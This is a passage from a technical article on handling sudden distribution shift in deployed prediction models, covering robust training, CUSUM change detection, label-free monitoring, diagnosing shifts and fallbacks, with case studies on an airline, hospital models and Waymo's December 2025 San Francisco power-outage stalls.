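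A simulation in the same study shows a possible source of such a trade-off. After robust training, the median share of attention that rows from rare groups gave to labelled rows from their own group rose from 23% to 56%. For rows from common groups, it fell from 97% to 64%.

### Matching the radius to the shift

Li and colleagues worked out how the value of DRO depends on the size of the actual shift. Write D for the Wasserstein distance between the old and new conditions, r for the radius, and L for the most that the loss can rise per unit of distance. With high probability, the model's loss in the new conditions exceeds the best achievable loss by at most

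L · max(D − r, 0) + caution penalty(r) + terms that do not depend on r

The first term is the part of the shift that the set does not cover. It shrinks as r grows and reaches zero at r = D. The caution penalty is zero at r = 0, which corresponds to ordinary training, and never falls as r grows.

Suppose L is 1, D is 10 and the penalty is 0.4 per unit of radius. The first two terms then add up as follows.

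| Radius | Uncovered shift | Caution penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 20 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 30 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

A radius equal to the shift is best, one twice as large still beats ordinary training, and one three times as large is worse. These comparisons use upper limits on the loss, so the actual loss may be lower. The benefit also depends on the penalty being small. In a simple example that Li and colleagues solve exactly, the penalty grows by 1 per unit of radius, so the total never falls below that of ordinary training.

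They also simulated ten shops that order stock before demand rises by an amount they can't predict. When the planners underestimated the rise, DRO generally still cost less than ordinary training, which led the shops to order too little. When the planners overestimated it and advance stock was cheap, DRO overstocked the shops and cost substantially more. This disadvantage shrank as advance stock became more expensive, because the shops then ordered less of it under DRO.

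The direction of the shift matters as much as its size. In another simulation, a seller had limited room for two products, and running out of the second was more costly. DRO therefore guarded against a shortage of the second product. When demand rose mainly for the first, a larger radius made the result worse.

A company has to choose the radius before it knows D. Duchi and Namkoong suggest deliberately splitting the training data into dissimilar validation sets, for example by outcome, and choosing the radius that works well across them. Shen and colleagues let the algorithm learn its robustness settings from held-out data, which avoids training a separate model for each candidate value. Both approaches use variation already in the records, so three years of ordinary trading will produce a radius suited to ordinary trading. The company's scenario list is probably a better guide to abrupt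 shifts. The company can simulate the drivers' strike, measure how far those orders lie from a normal month's, and use that distance as the radius.

Robust satisficing, a newer alternative, starts from an acceptable level of loss instead of a radius, much as a reverse stress test does. It then makes any loss beyond that level grow as slowly as possible as the shift gets larger. In the simulated shops, it cost less than DRO when planners greatly underestimated the rise in demand and advance stock was cheap. DRO could be the better choice when planners overestimated the rise and advance stock was expensive.

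### Where robust training is worth trying

Duan and colleagues defend DRO by noting that data from the new conditions are often unavailable when a team is building its model, which is a fair point, especially for abrupt shifts. The benchmarks also test something slightly different from what DRO is designed to do, since they measure accuracy in one new condition per task, while DRO limits the loss over a whole set of conditions. The reply is that a company also faces one condition at a time, and a limit on the worst case is of little use if real shifts seldom come near that case.

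The case for worst-case training is strongest when the company knows the groups and expects mainly their proportions to change. A model with acceptable error in every group also has acceptable error under any mix of them, including one that appears overnight. The company does not have to detect the change or retrain the model, which helps when the shift is abrupt.

DRO is also useful for small samples. Ordinary training on only a few hundred records can fit quirks that will not recur, and DRO with a small radius limits this. Li and colleagues note that most existing guarantees for DRO let the radius shrink to zero as data accumulate, so these guarantees concern overfitting more than large shifts. DRO helps less when a problem's constraints leave little choice of solution. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* (2026) finds that ordinary training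 tends to hold up under moderate shifts in highly constrained problems.

Group DRO suits the grocery company's evening orders from small stores well, because the company can name the group, has thousands of past examples and has reason to think the group's share could triple. It should try upweighting first, because that is simpler and may achieve most of the gain, and then compare both models with the current one on normal orders and on the stress tests. For hoarding, its engineers would probably do better to supply the model with live sales and delivery figures instead.

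## Detecting a sudden shift in time to act

Robust training gives the grocery company little protection against hoarding, so it needs to find out within hours that its stock model has stopped working. The company can track the share of wrong predictions, but that share also varies by chance. Staff will soon ignore an alarm that goes off after every bad hour, but one that requires overwhelming evidence will go off after most of the damage has happened.

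Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the trade-off between detecting a change quickly and avoiding false alarms, using a noisy signal whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations. With an alarm threshold of 2, the detector finds the change 60 observations later. Lowering the threshold to 1 would speed up detection but cause a false alarm at observation 112.

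### The CUSUM algorithm

The detector in that example is CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. It keeps a running score of the evidence for a change. Suppose the stock model is normally wrong for 7% of orders and the company wants to detect a jump to 39%. Each time a shopper reports an outcome, the computer takes four steps:

1. It divides the probability of that outcome at the new error rate by its probability at the old one, and takes the logarithm. A wrong prediction gives ln(0.39/0.07) = 1.72, and a right one gives ln(0.61/0.93) = −0.42.
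2. It adds the result to the running score.
3. If the score is now below zero, it resets the score to zero.
4. If the score has reached the threshold, it raises the alarm.

While the error rate stays at 7%, the sum in step 2 lowers the score by an average of 0.27 per outcome, and the reset in step 3 keeps it close to zero. After a jump to 39%, the score rises by an average of 0.41 per outcome. The reset makes the method fast. Without it, a year of good predictions at 1,000 orders a day would leave the score near −99,000, and new errors would have to bring it all the way back up before the alarm could go off.

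The threshold sets the rate of false alarms. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) explain in *Beyond boundaries* that a threshold of ln(γ) guarantees an average of at least γ outcomes before a false alarm. The threshold is 11.5 for one false alarm per 100,000 outcomes, or about one every 100 days at this company, and seven wrong predictions in a row would reach it.

### The shortest possible delay

In 1971 Gary Lorden, a statistician at the California Institute of Technology, worked out how quickly any method can detect a change in the worst case. Lorden let the change come at the least convenient moment, after the least helpful run of data. For CUSUM, that means a change that arrives when the score is at zero. When false alarms are rare,

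shortest worst-case delay ≈ ln(γ) / KL(new ‖ old)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reverse stress tests. Here it measures how much evidence of the change each new outcome provides on average. For an error rate that moves from p₀ to p₁, *Quickest Change Point Detection with Measurements over a Lossy Link* (2025) gives it as

KL = p₁ · ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) · ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

Lorden proved that CUSUM comes close to this limit when false alarms are rare. Fifteen years later, George Moustakides proved that, whatever the rate of false alarms, no method has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM with the right threshold. For the jump from 7% to 39%, the KL divergence is 0.413, so the delay is about 11.5/0.413 = 28 outcomes.

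| Error rate after the shift | KL | Outcomes needed, one false alarm per 100,000 | Outcomes needed, one per 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.00074 | 15,600 | 18,800 |
| 10% | 0.0062 | 1,870 | 2,240 |
| 20% | 0.090 | 129 | 154 |
| 39% | 0.413 | 28 | 33 |

At 1,000 orders a day, the company can confirm the jump to 39% within an hour, while confirming a rise to 8% takes over two weeks. Making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection of the large shift by only about five outcomes. A company concerned mainly with large shifts can therefore use a strict threshold.

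Xie and colleagues call Lorden's measure pessimistic because it assumes the worst possible data before the change. A milder measure, which averages over the possible data before the change, leads to the same formula when false alarms are rare, so the pessimistic assumption makes little difference in that case.

The worst case covers only the timing of the change. The calculation also assumes that the new error rate is known, but nobody knows it in advance. If the company tunes CUSUM to 39% and the error rate rises to only 15%, the score still falls on average, and the alarm sounds only after an unlucky run of errors. *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024) describes tuning the detector to the least favourable distribution in a stated family, to guard against the worst case. For the grocery company, that means tuning it to the smallest rise worth detecting. A detector tuned to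 10% needs about 97 outcomes to detect the jump to 39%, compared with 28 for one tuned to 39%. The difference is roughly an hour of orders, a short delay that is worth accepting to catch milder shifts as well.

Another option is the generalised likelihood ratio test, which estimates the new error rate from the data as they arrive. Lorden showed that, for a broad family of distributions, its delay in detecting a shift of any size approaches the shortest possible as false alarms become rarer.

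These results also assume that outcomes are independent. If a bakery van breaks down, seven customers in a row may miss the same loaf and set off the alarm. The company could count each product in each store only once a day, or replay last year's orders to see how often the alarm would have gone off.

### Label delay

The grocery company learns most outcomes on the same day, but many services wait far longer. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of fraud, which a bank may confirm only after an investigation or a customer's complaint, and loan default, which comes months after the lending decision. The paper's main case is a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. The model scores each subscription a week before it expires, and the service counts a customer as lost after 30 days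 without renewal, so labels arrive 37 days after the predictions.

If that service scores 1,000 customers a day, it makes 37,000 predictions under the new conditions before it has labels for a full day of them. CUSUM then needs perhaps 28 labels to detect the shift, so a better algorithm could cut at most an hour from a delay of more than five weeks.

Early labels can also mislead. Customers who renew do so within the 30 days, while those who leave count as lost only at the end, so the early labels include hardly any departures. A monitor that uses labels as they arrive will miss most cases where the model wrongly predicted that a customer would stay.

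A better remedy is to collect some labels sooner. A few labels are enough to confirm a large shift, so the grocery company could send staff to check 30 shelves as soon as anything looks odd. A lender can't do this, because nobody can find out today whether a new borrower will repay.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many synthetic ones, which a second model guesses. In its simplest form, their estimate is

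estimated error = synthetic error on unchecked cases + (true error − synthetic error) on checked cases

Suppose the stock model's error is 5% when measured with guessed labels on 10,000 unchecked orders. On 100 orders that staff have checked, its error is 4% with the guessed labels and 12% with the true ones. The guesses understate the error by 8 percentage points on the checked orders, so the corrected estimate is 5% + 8% = 13%. This correction removes the bias however bad the guesses are, and good guesses make the estimate more precise than one based on the 100 checked orders alone. The monitor raises an alarm once there is strong enough evidence that the error exceeds its original level by more than a chosen tolerance. The user sets an upper limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

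The method can be slow to detect an abrupt shift after a long good record because it tests the average error since monitoring began. If the error is 7% for 100 days and then jumps to 39%, with a tolerance of five points, the average takes another 19 days to cross the limit. CUSUM's reset avoids this delay. A company could restart Zhang and colleagues' monitor every week, but it would then have to divide the permitted chance of a false alarm among the weeks.

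### Monitoring without labels

When labels are slow or missing, a company can still watch the inputs and the model's outputs. Some useful signals are simple. For example, the driverless taxi company Waymo now gets an alert when requests for help surge.

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared ways of testing whether new data come from the same distribution as old data. They simulated shifts such as added noise and missing classes in two standard collections of small images. The best approach generally compared the probabilities that an existing classifier assigned to each class, rather than the raw images. For each class, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions of these probabilities. With ten classes and an overall significance level of 5%, detecting a shift requires a difference significant at the 0.5%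 level in at least one class.

Such a test measures whether the data changed, not whether the model got worse. With 1,000 old and 1,000 new orders, a single test at the 5% level detects a gap of about 6 percentage points, but with 100,000 of each it detects a gap of 0.6 points, which may not matter. A large service would therefore find a "significant" shift on most days. Even if nothing changed, a daily test at the 5% level would raise a false alarm every 20 days on average.

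The tests can also miss real failures. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that inputs can change without changing the classifier's outputs, and they do not offer the method as a defence against worst-case attacks. No test on inputs can detect a pure concept shift, in which the relationship between inputs and labels changes but the distribution of inputs does not. Hoarding would probably trigger such a test anyway, because customers order more flour while the shelves empty, but a clerk who stops updating the stock records might not.

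To find out whether a shift is harmful, staff can train another classifier to tell new cases from old ones, obtain true labels for the cases that look most clearly new, and check the model on those. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this as a heuristic, and it suits an abrupt shift well because it uses a few expensive labels on the cases most likely to reveal a problem. The model's error on those cases will not match its error on all cases, though.

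Newer monitors start with an imaginary £1 and place bets that would be fair if nothing had changed. Without a change, the chance of the balance ever reaching £100 is at most 1%, so the company can set the alarm at £100 and check after every order without accumulating false alarms. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) applies this idea to a model's error. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) applies a version of it to material such as text, and updates the bets as it gathers evidence about how the data are changing. On three real datasets, one of them from software that drafts doctors' notes, these adaptive monitors found shifts faster than fixed ones at the same level of false alarms. They needed as few as 30 cases from the old conditions to control false alarms.

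Other methods try to estimate how much the model's error has grown. The simplest reweights old labelled cases, as the stress tests did, but to match the new inputs instead of a hypothetical mix. It needs no new labels, but the estimate is right only if the model's error within each kind of order has stayed the same, and hoarding would change it.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) draws alternative versions of the model and monitors how much their predictions disagree. The method aims to ignore harmless shifts, but its guarantee depends on assumptions about how the data change. Zhang and colleagues point out that the assumptions behind label-free monitoring are hard to validate. This is a strong reason to respond to a label-free alarm by checking some cases, and to be cautious about taking the absence of an alarm as reassurance.

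### Population changes and broken pipelines

The same change in the inputs can come from the world or from the company's own software. Leest and colleagues give the example of a fall in recorded listening at the streaming service. If customers really are listening less, more of them will leave. If the software has failed to match customers to their listening records and filled the gaps with zeros, customers are as likely to stay as before.

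The researchers simulated both changes and tried to estimate the model's F1 score without new labels. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged customers who left with the share of leavers the model flagged. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

| What really happened | Estimate assuming no change | Estimate assuming customers changed | Estimate assuming the data broke |
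|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the activity records were lost | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was right. When both changes happened together, simply reusing the old score was better than either.

Their own method, from October 2026, estimates a model's accuracy using logs that data systems already keep, such as records of failed table look-ups. It copies the faults onto old labelled data, for example by blanking out customers' ages at the rate seen in the new data. It then reweights those records to match the current customers on variables that the faults did not affect, runs the model on them and compares its predictions with the known outcomes. In the streaming case with missing data, the estimate was off by 2.95 percentage points on average, compared with 4.87 for reweighting alone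 and 13.45 for assuming no change.

The method can also estimate how much each repair would help. In one simulated week, a failed look-up affected many customer profiles, but fixing it would have helped little. A fault in the payment data looked smaller but mattered most. These estimates may be more useful than the overall one during an incident, when engineers can fix only one thing at a time.

These results are good, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers created the faults themselves and, in the main experiments, gave the method a correct list of them. In a twelve-week demonstration, the method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of customers leaving nearly doubled. The researchers had not created that fall and did not establish its cause. This was only one week, but it was the closest thing in the study to a natural abrupt shift.

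### Finding out which kind of shift it is

Once some labels from the new conditions arrive, the company can ask why the model got worse. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split the rise in loss into three parts. Their method compares the old and new conditions on a shared mix of inputs, which gives most weight to cases that are common in both. If a kind of case has share p before the shift and q after it, its weight in the shared mix is proportional to

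p · q / (p + q)

Suppose a lockdown raises the stock model's error from 7% to 39%, as follows.

| Kind of order | Share before | Share after | Shared mix | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 75% | 25% | 60% | 5% | 15% |
| Evening | 25% | 25% | 40% | 13% | 23% |
| Bulk | 0% | 50% | 0% | none | 59% |

On the shared mix, the error is 8.2% at the old error rates and 18.2% at the new ones. The rise of 32 percentage points therefore splits into:

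- **A harder mix of familiar orders:** 8.2 − 7 = 1.2 points. This is covariate shift, and the company can respond by reweighting its old data towards evening orders and retraining.
- **Changed outcomes for familiar orders:** 18.2 − 8.2 = 10 points. This is concept shift. Reweighting old data will not fix it, so the company needs new labels or a new input, such as live sales figures.
- **Unfamiliar orders:** 39 − 18.2 = 20.8 points. Cai and colleagues class this as covariate shift too, but the old data contain no bulk orders to reweight. The company has to collect labels for bulk orders specifically.

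Real data rarely fall neatly into three kinds, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. Cases it can't place confidently count as shared. In their main example, a model trained to predict employment in West Virginia was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. If most of that drop came from people whose characteristics are rare in West Virginia, surveying those groups in Maryland might be enough. If people with the same characteristics had different chances of being employed in the two states, the model would need either much more data from Maryland or additional variables.

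The method needs labels from the new conditions, so late labels delay the diagnosis as well as the alarm. The method is also less informative after an extreme shift. If nearly every order is of a new kind, nearly all the loss falls under "unfamiliar orders", and the company can't tell whether those orders would have been hard to predict anyway or whether the lockdown changed their outcomes.

### An airline and a hospital in the pandemic

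Garg, Shukla and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Shift in Airline Customer Behavior during COVID-19*, studied the models that a large airline used to price ticket add-ons. One model predicted whether a customer would buy an add-on. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random buyer above a random non-buyer, fell from 75% in training to 50% in use, which is no better than guessing.

The airline's model had passed exhaustive offline checks with K-fold cross-validation, which splits the old data into several parts and tests the model on each part after training it on the others. The training data all came from March to December 2019, so every split still tested the model on customers from 2019.

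Garg and colleagues found that during the pandemic airline customers booked closer to departure, travelled alone more often and bought more one-way tickets. The chance that a given kind of customer would buy an add-on changed too. A method that looked only for unusual inputs needed no pandemic data for training, but the method for detecting changed buying behaviour needed a significant amount. The researchers trained the second method on bookings from March to August 2020 and tested it on September's, so it would have been of little use to an airline setting prices in April. They proposed several responses, including reweighting and separate models for each pattern, but did not test them.

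The pandemic affected a hospital model very differently. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) followed a University of Michigan model that predicts which patients will catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that spreads in hospitals. They compared the year from July 2019 with the year from July 2020.

| Data | AUC (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
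|---|---|---|
| 2019–20, research database | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21, research database | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21, live data | 0.767 | 0.189 |

With the same data source, the model ranked patients slightly better in the second year. The small overall drop in AUC came from the live data feed, which recorded some medicines and locations differently and failed entirely on ten days. These differences in AUC are well within the margin of error, since only 188 patients caught the infection in the second year. The first year also includes the start of the pandemic, but in a separate monthly comparison the model generally did slightly better during COVID-19 than before it. Ötles and colleagues suspect that stricter hygiene left fewer infections caught in the hospital, and that the remaining cases were easier to predict.

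A monitor on the inputs could easily have raised an alarm here, because 116 of the model's 8,070 inputs differed significantly between the two years. Switching the model off would have removed a tool that still ranked patients as well as before. However, the Brier score, which measures how far the predicted risks are from what happened, got worse, mostly because of the new period rather than the live feed. With an alert threshold set in advance, the share of flagged patients who went on to have the infection fell from 3.6% to 2.6%. A hospital that isolates a fixed number of its highest-risk patients could have carried on as before, but one that acts on the risk figure itself would have needed to recalibrate the scores.

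## Keeping a service safe while the model cannot be relied on

After an alarm, the grocery company may need weeks to build a new stock model, and customers keep ordering in the meantime. The company has to prepare a fallback in advance, meaning a way to run the service while the model is unreliable, because its staff will have no time to do so on the first day of a lockdown.

### Six kinds of fallback

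A fallback is useful only if it still works in the conditions that broke the model, so the last column of this table matters most.

| Fallback | Trigger | Cost | What it shares with the failed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstaining on uncertain cases | A low confidence score on one case | Staff time, or no answer for that customer | The model itself, which produces the score |
| Simple rule | An alarm from monitoring | Lower accuracy in normal conditions | Any input the rule uses |
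| Older model | A failure soon after an update | Some accuracy | Most of its inputs and training data |
| Human decisions | An abstention or an alarm | Wages and delay | The records on the staff's screens |
| Restricted operation | A failure in one area, product or time of day | The service in that part | The model, which still runs elsewhere |
| Full pause | Harm that milder options can't limit | The whole service | Whatever the shutdown needs, such as power and phones |

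An older model is the easiest fallback to prepare, since the company only has to keep a copy. It works well when the company's own update caused the failure. It is nearly useless when shoppers start hoarding, because last year's model was also trained when flour was in stock.

Simple rules have fewer inputs that can go wrong, and the notice "stock uncertain" has none. A more helpful rule might show an item as available if a shopper found it within the past two hours, but during panic buying that rule would fail for the same reason as the model.

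Staff who take over decisions from the model can notice things it has no input for, such as a queue around the block. But they will repeat many of its mistakes if they rely on out-of-date stock records, and a lockdown may keep them at home. Using the model for only some products, such as milk but not flour, requires someone to know which products it still handles reliably.

A full pause can also do harm. If the grocery company closes its app, some housebound customers get no food. A driverless car that stops in the middle of a junction endangers everyone else. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a vehicle should reach when it can't continue. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that the definition needs a minimum standard, which a car that merely pauses in a traffic lane may not meet.

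The company can switch models before it is sure that conditions have shifted. In the earlier three-option example, the more stable model B has a lower expected loss than model A once the chance of a severe shock exceeds about 10%. B costs £3,000 more than A in a normal month and £25,000 less in a severe shock. An unnecessary day on B therefore costs about £100, while a day's delay in switching to B during a severe shock costs about £830. If the switch is easy to reverse, the company should make it early and investigate afterwards.

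### Why confidence scores can fail under shift

A model that abstains needs a confidence score, usually the probability it assigns to its top answer. The company picks a threshold and sends every case below it to staff. The two measures of the result are the share of cases the model still answers and its error on those cases.

Suppose that in normal conditions the stock model answers 90% of orders and gets 3% of those wrong. It would get 43% of the other 10% wrong, so if it answered every order, its error rate would be 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 43% = 7%. Abstaining therefore cuts the error rate on the orders it answers by more than half, from 7% to 3%.

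Now hoarding starts. Dry goods make up 40% of orders, the model gives all of them a high score, and it is wrong for 80% of them. The other 60% of orders behave as before.

share answered = 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 100% = 94%

error on answered orders = (0.54 × 3% + 0.40 × 80%) / 0.94 = 36%

The model now abstains on 6% of orders instead of 10%, so staff receive fewer doubtful cases on the day it fails. This happens because the score estimates P(Y | X) from old records. If flour was on the shelf at noon on 97% of past Tuesdays, the score is 97%, and it stays at 97% after the shelves empty because the inputs have not changed.

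Unfamiliar inputs can produce even higher scores. Suppose a simple model estimates the log-odds that an item is on the shelf as

3 − 0.5 × hours since a shopper last found it

This formula may fit well if the gaps in the training data are all under eight hours. If the store closes for a day, the gap can reach 40 hours, which makes the log-odds −17. The model then estimates about a 1 in 24 million chance that the item is there, although staff refilled the shelves while the store was closed. The formula gives more extreme probabilities the further an input lies from the data, but abstention requires them to become less extreme.

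The company can reject any input outside the range of the training data, which would catch the closure but not the hoarding. To detect the hoarding, staff can check a random sample of the confident predictions. In a sample of 30, they would normally find about one error, but during the hoarding they would find about eleven. That increase is enough to justify overriding the confidence scores and switching the whole service to another fallback.

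Abstention can also fail when the model's confidence scores fall as they should, because staff may receive more orders than they can handle. If staff normally handle a tenth of orders and half of a day's orders drop below the threshold, they receive five times their usual work.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's driverless taxis had a problem on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks a remote employee for confirmation and waits for the reply. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment, and they worked in smaller outages.

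In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 PM. The company detected the first dark traffic signals around noon and reported no notable problems for the next few hours. At about 3 PM, it began calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. Around 5 PM, confirmation requests rose far above normal, replies slowed, and some cars stood still at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 PM.

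During those eleven hours, the fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the remaining vehicles. Some accounts, including that of SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, misreported the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars, though the fleet had only 829 vehicles.

SFCTA's account of a March 2026 hearing lists at least three Waymo cars that hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that at 5:46 PM the mayor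 was texting Waymo's co-chief executive about a blocked fire engine.

The two sides also seem to disagree about when the trouble began. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, said problems with the cars started "almost immediately", just as the city went dark. If she meant nightfall, at about 5 PM in late December, the accounts agree.

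Waymo says that dark signals did not cause every stop, and that only an expert review of each one could establish whether the car needed help. Its count of 1,593 stops also includes cars that stood in ordinary congestion, yielded to a stationary vehicle or reacted to erratic drivers. The objection is fair, and the count probably overstates the confirmation problem. But at five minutes per stop, one reviewer could have checked them all in about 133 hours, and Waymo gave no corrected figure when it filed its answer six weeks after the outage. The company also accepts that slow replies left some cars standing at dark junctions.

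The individual cars mostly coped, crossing more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, therefore called the incident an "operational management failure", Fortune reported. He said Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began to have trouble.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out. Waymo's Chinmay Jain explained at the hearing that cars in a marked region no longer need to contact remote staff at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This is a good remedy for another power cut because it removes most of the requests to staff. However, it also removes a safety check, and it would not help in a flood or an earthquake,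 when cars would send other kinds of request.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether Waymo has enough remote staff. Waymo's *Advice, not control* says about 70 were on duty worldwide in February 2026, for 3,000 vehicles. Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars need help. Seven companies, including Waymo, answered a US senator's questions about remote assistance, but none disclosed that rate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

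### How a queue fills within minutes

Suppose a company has 800 cars on the road and its remote staff can handle 40 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car sends one request per 80 minutes of driving, so the staff receive 10 requests a minute, a quarter of their capacity.

Call centres usually choose their staffing with the Erlang C formula, which Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies to driverless cars. It gives the chance that a request has to wait:

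P(wait) = T / (Σ Aˡ/l! + T), where T = (Aᴺ/N!) · N/(N − A)

N is the number of staff, A is the average number of requests in progress, and the sum runs from l = 0 to N − 1. If each request takes a minute, the company has N = 40 and A = 10, and the chance of a wait is less than one in a trillion. With half the staff, only 0.4% of requests would have to wait, so by this formula 40 people look like a waste of money.

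Then the power fails, and each car sends a request after every 8 minutes of driving. If all 800 cars were moving, they would send 100 requests a minute, and the staff can clear only 40. A waiting car sends no further requests, so the queue stops growing once the cars still moving send 40 a minute. With W cars waiting,

(800 − W) / 8 = 40, so W = 480

Each of these 480 cars waits 480/40 = 12 minutes, drives for 8 and then stops again. The queue reaches about 220 cars after five minutes and 340 after ten, so a manager who takes an hour to decide on a pause will face a nearly full queue for most of that hour.

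| Change | Cars waiting | Wait for each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 480 | 12 minutes |
| Twice the staff | 160 | 2 minutes |
| Half as many requests per car | 160 | 4 minutes |
| Half as many cars | 80 | 2 minutes |

Taking half the cars off the road leaves the fewest cars stopped, and it needs no extra staff. The largest fleet the staff can support without a lasting queue is the number of requests they clear per minute multiplied by the minutes a car drives between requests. That is 3,200 cars on a normal day and 320 during the power cut.

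Real queues can be worse, because the calculation assumes that every reply gets a car moving. Smith noticed that some of Waymo's cars were blocking others. If staff answer requests in order of arrival, they may spend time on a car that can't move until they have helped the one in front. Smith speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays much longer than the staff shortage alone would.

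By Goodall's figures, about 19,000 remote operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States if cars need help once per 397 hours of driving and each request takes five minutes. But Boston alone has about 147,000 vehicles on the road at an average moment. If an event left them all needing a remote driver, they would require nearly eight times that national workforce.

The usual formula for staffing remote support treats requests as independent, so it fails when a power cut makes many cars across a city ask for help at once. In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) model requests that arrive in large batches, and let the number of staff grow in proportion to the batch size. They conclude that remote support is still much more efficient than a safety driver in every car. However, each of their batches comes from a single car, which sends many simulated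 versions of its situation to several people at once. A planner using the method for a power cut has to supply the size of a batch from a whole city.

### Sepsis alerts in the first wave of the pandemic

Nurses also have limited time to respond to alerts. In the study of 24 US hospitals by Wong and colleagues, described earlier, daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% while patient numbers fell by 35%. The University of Michigan paused its alerts after nurses complained.

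The rise in alerts does not prove that the model had become less accurate. Karandeep Singh explains in University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that a score of 6 out of 100 was enough for an alert at Michigan, and that the score is the percentage chance of sepsis within six hours. If the scores are right, a patient at the threshold has only a 6% chance of sepsis in that time, so a ward full of sicker patients will produce many more alerts without any loss of accuracy.

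The cancelled operations can explain only part of the change. If none of the roughly 3,500 missing patients would have caused an alert, the remaining 6,634 would still have produced the old total of 953 alerts a day. That would raise the share of patients with alerts from 9% to 14%, but the actual share was 21%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker than before or whom the model scored wrongly. Wong and colleagues can't separate the two, but they note that more than a quarter of hospital patients with COVID-19 in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so it is plausible that many of the alerts were justified.

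The response might have been the same for the nurses either way. Switching off the alerts gave them time but also removed the correct warnings. Raising the alert threshold would have been a milder restriction, because it keeps the warnings for patients with the highest scores. Returning to the simple clinical rules used before such models would probably not have helped, because those rules react to signs such as fever and fast breathing, which are common in COVID-19. Staff could also have chosen the wrong treatment even after a correct alert, because many hospitals' sepsis procedures assume a bacterial infection.

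Alert volume is easy to monitor because counting alerts requires no labels. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with alerts rose from 11% in the second week after the first COVID-19 case to 15% in the third and 21% in the fourth. A hospital that had decided in advance how many alerts its nurses could handle might have raised the alert threshold about a week before the nurses complained.

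### Sizing and rehearsing the fallback

Both examples imply that a company should size its fallback for the number of cases that could need it at once, and rehearse it. Average demand is a poor guide to that number, since the fleet in the queue example normally uses a quarter of its staff's capacity. In some failures, every car in a city could need the fallback at the same time. Gioino (2026) reports that on 31 March 2026, over a hundred driverless taxis from the Chinese company Baidu stopped at once in Wuhan, trapping passengers for up to two hours.

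Avoiding a lasting queue in the power-cut example would be expensive, because the company would need staff for 100 requests a minute, and 90% of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. It can instead plan to reduce demand. For example, it could decide in advance to keep at most 320 cars on the road once requests reach one per 8 minutes of driving, and send the rest to parking places it has already chosen. It could also train staff from other departments as a reserve. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

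Each part of the fallback needs its own capacity calculation. Waymo needed remote staff to answer requests from its cars, people to answer the hotline, crews to fetch stranded vehicles, and depots to park them in. The power cut strained all four. SFCTA reports that Waymo also blamed the surge in requests from cars for the slow hotline, which suggests that the two services were not separate enough. Smith raises the possibility that a power cut could also take down wireless communications, in which case no number of remote staff would help.

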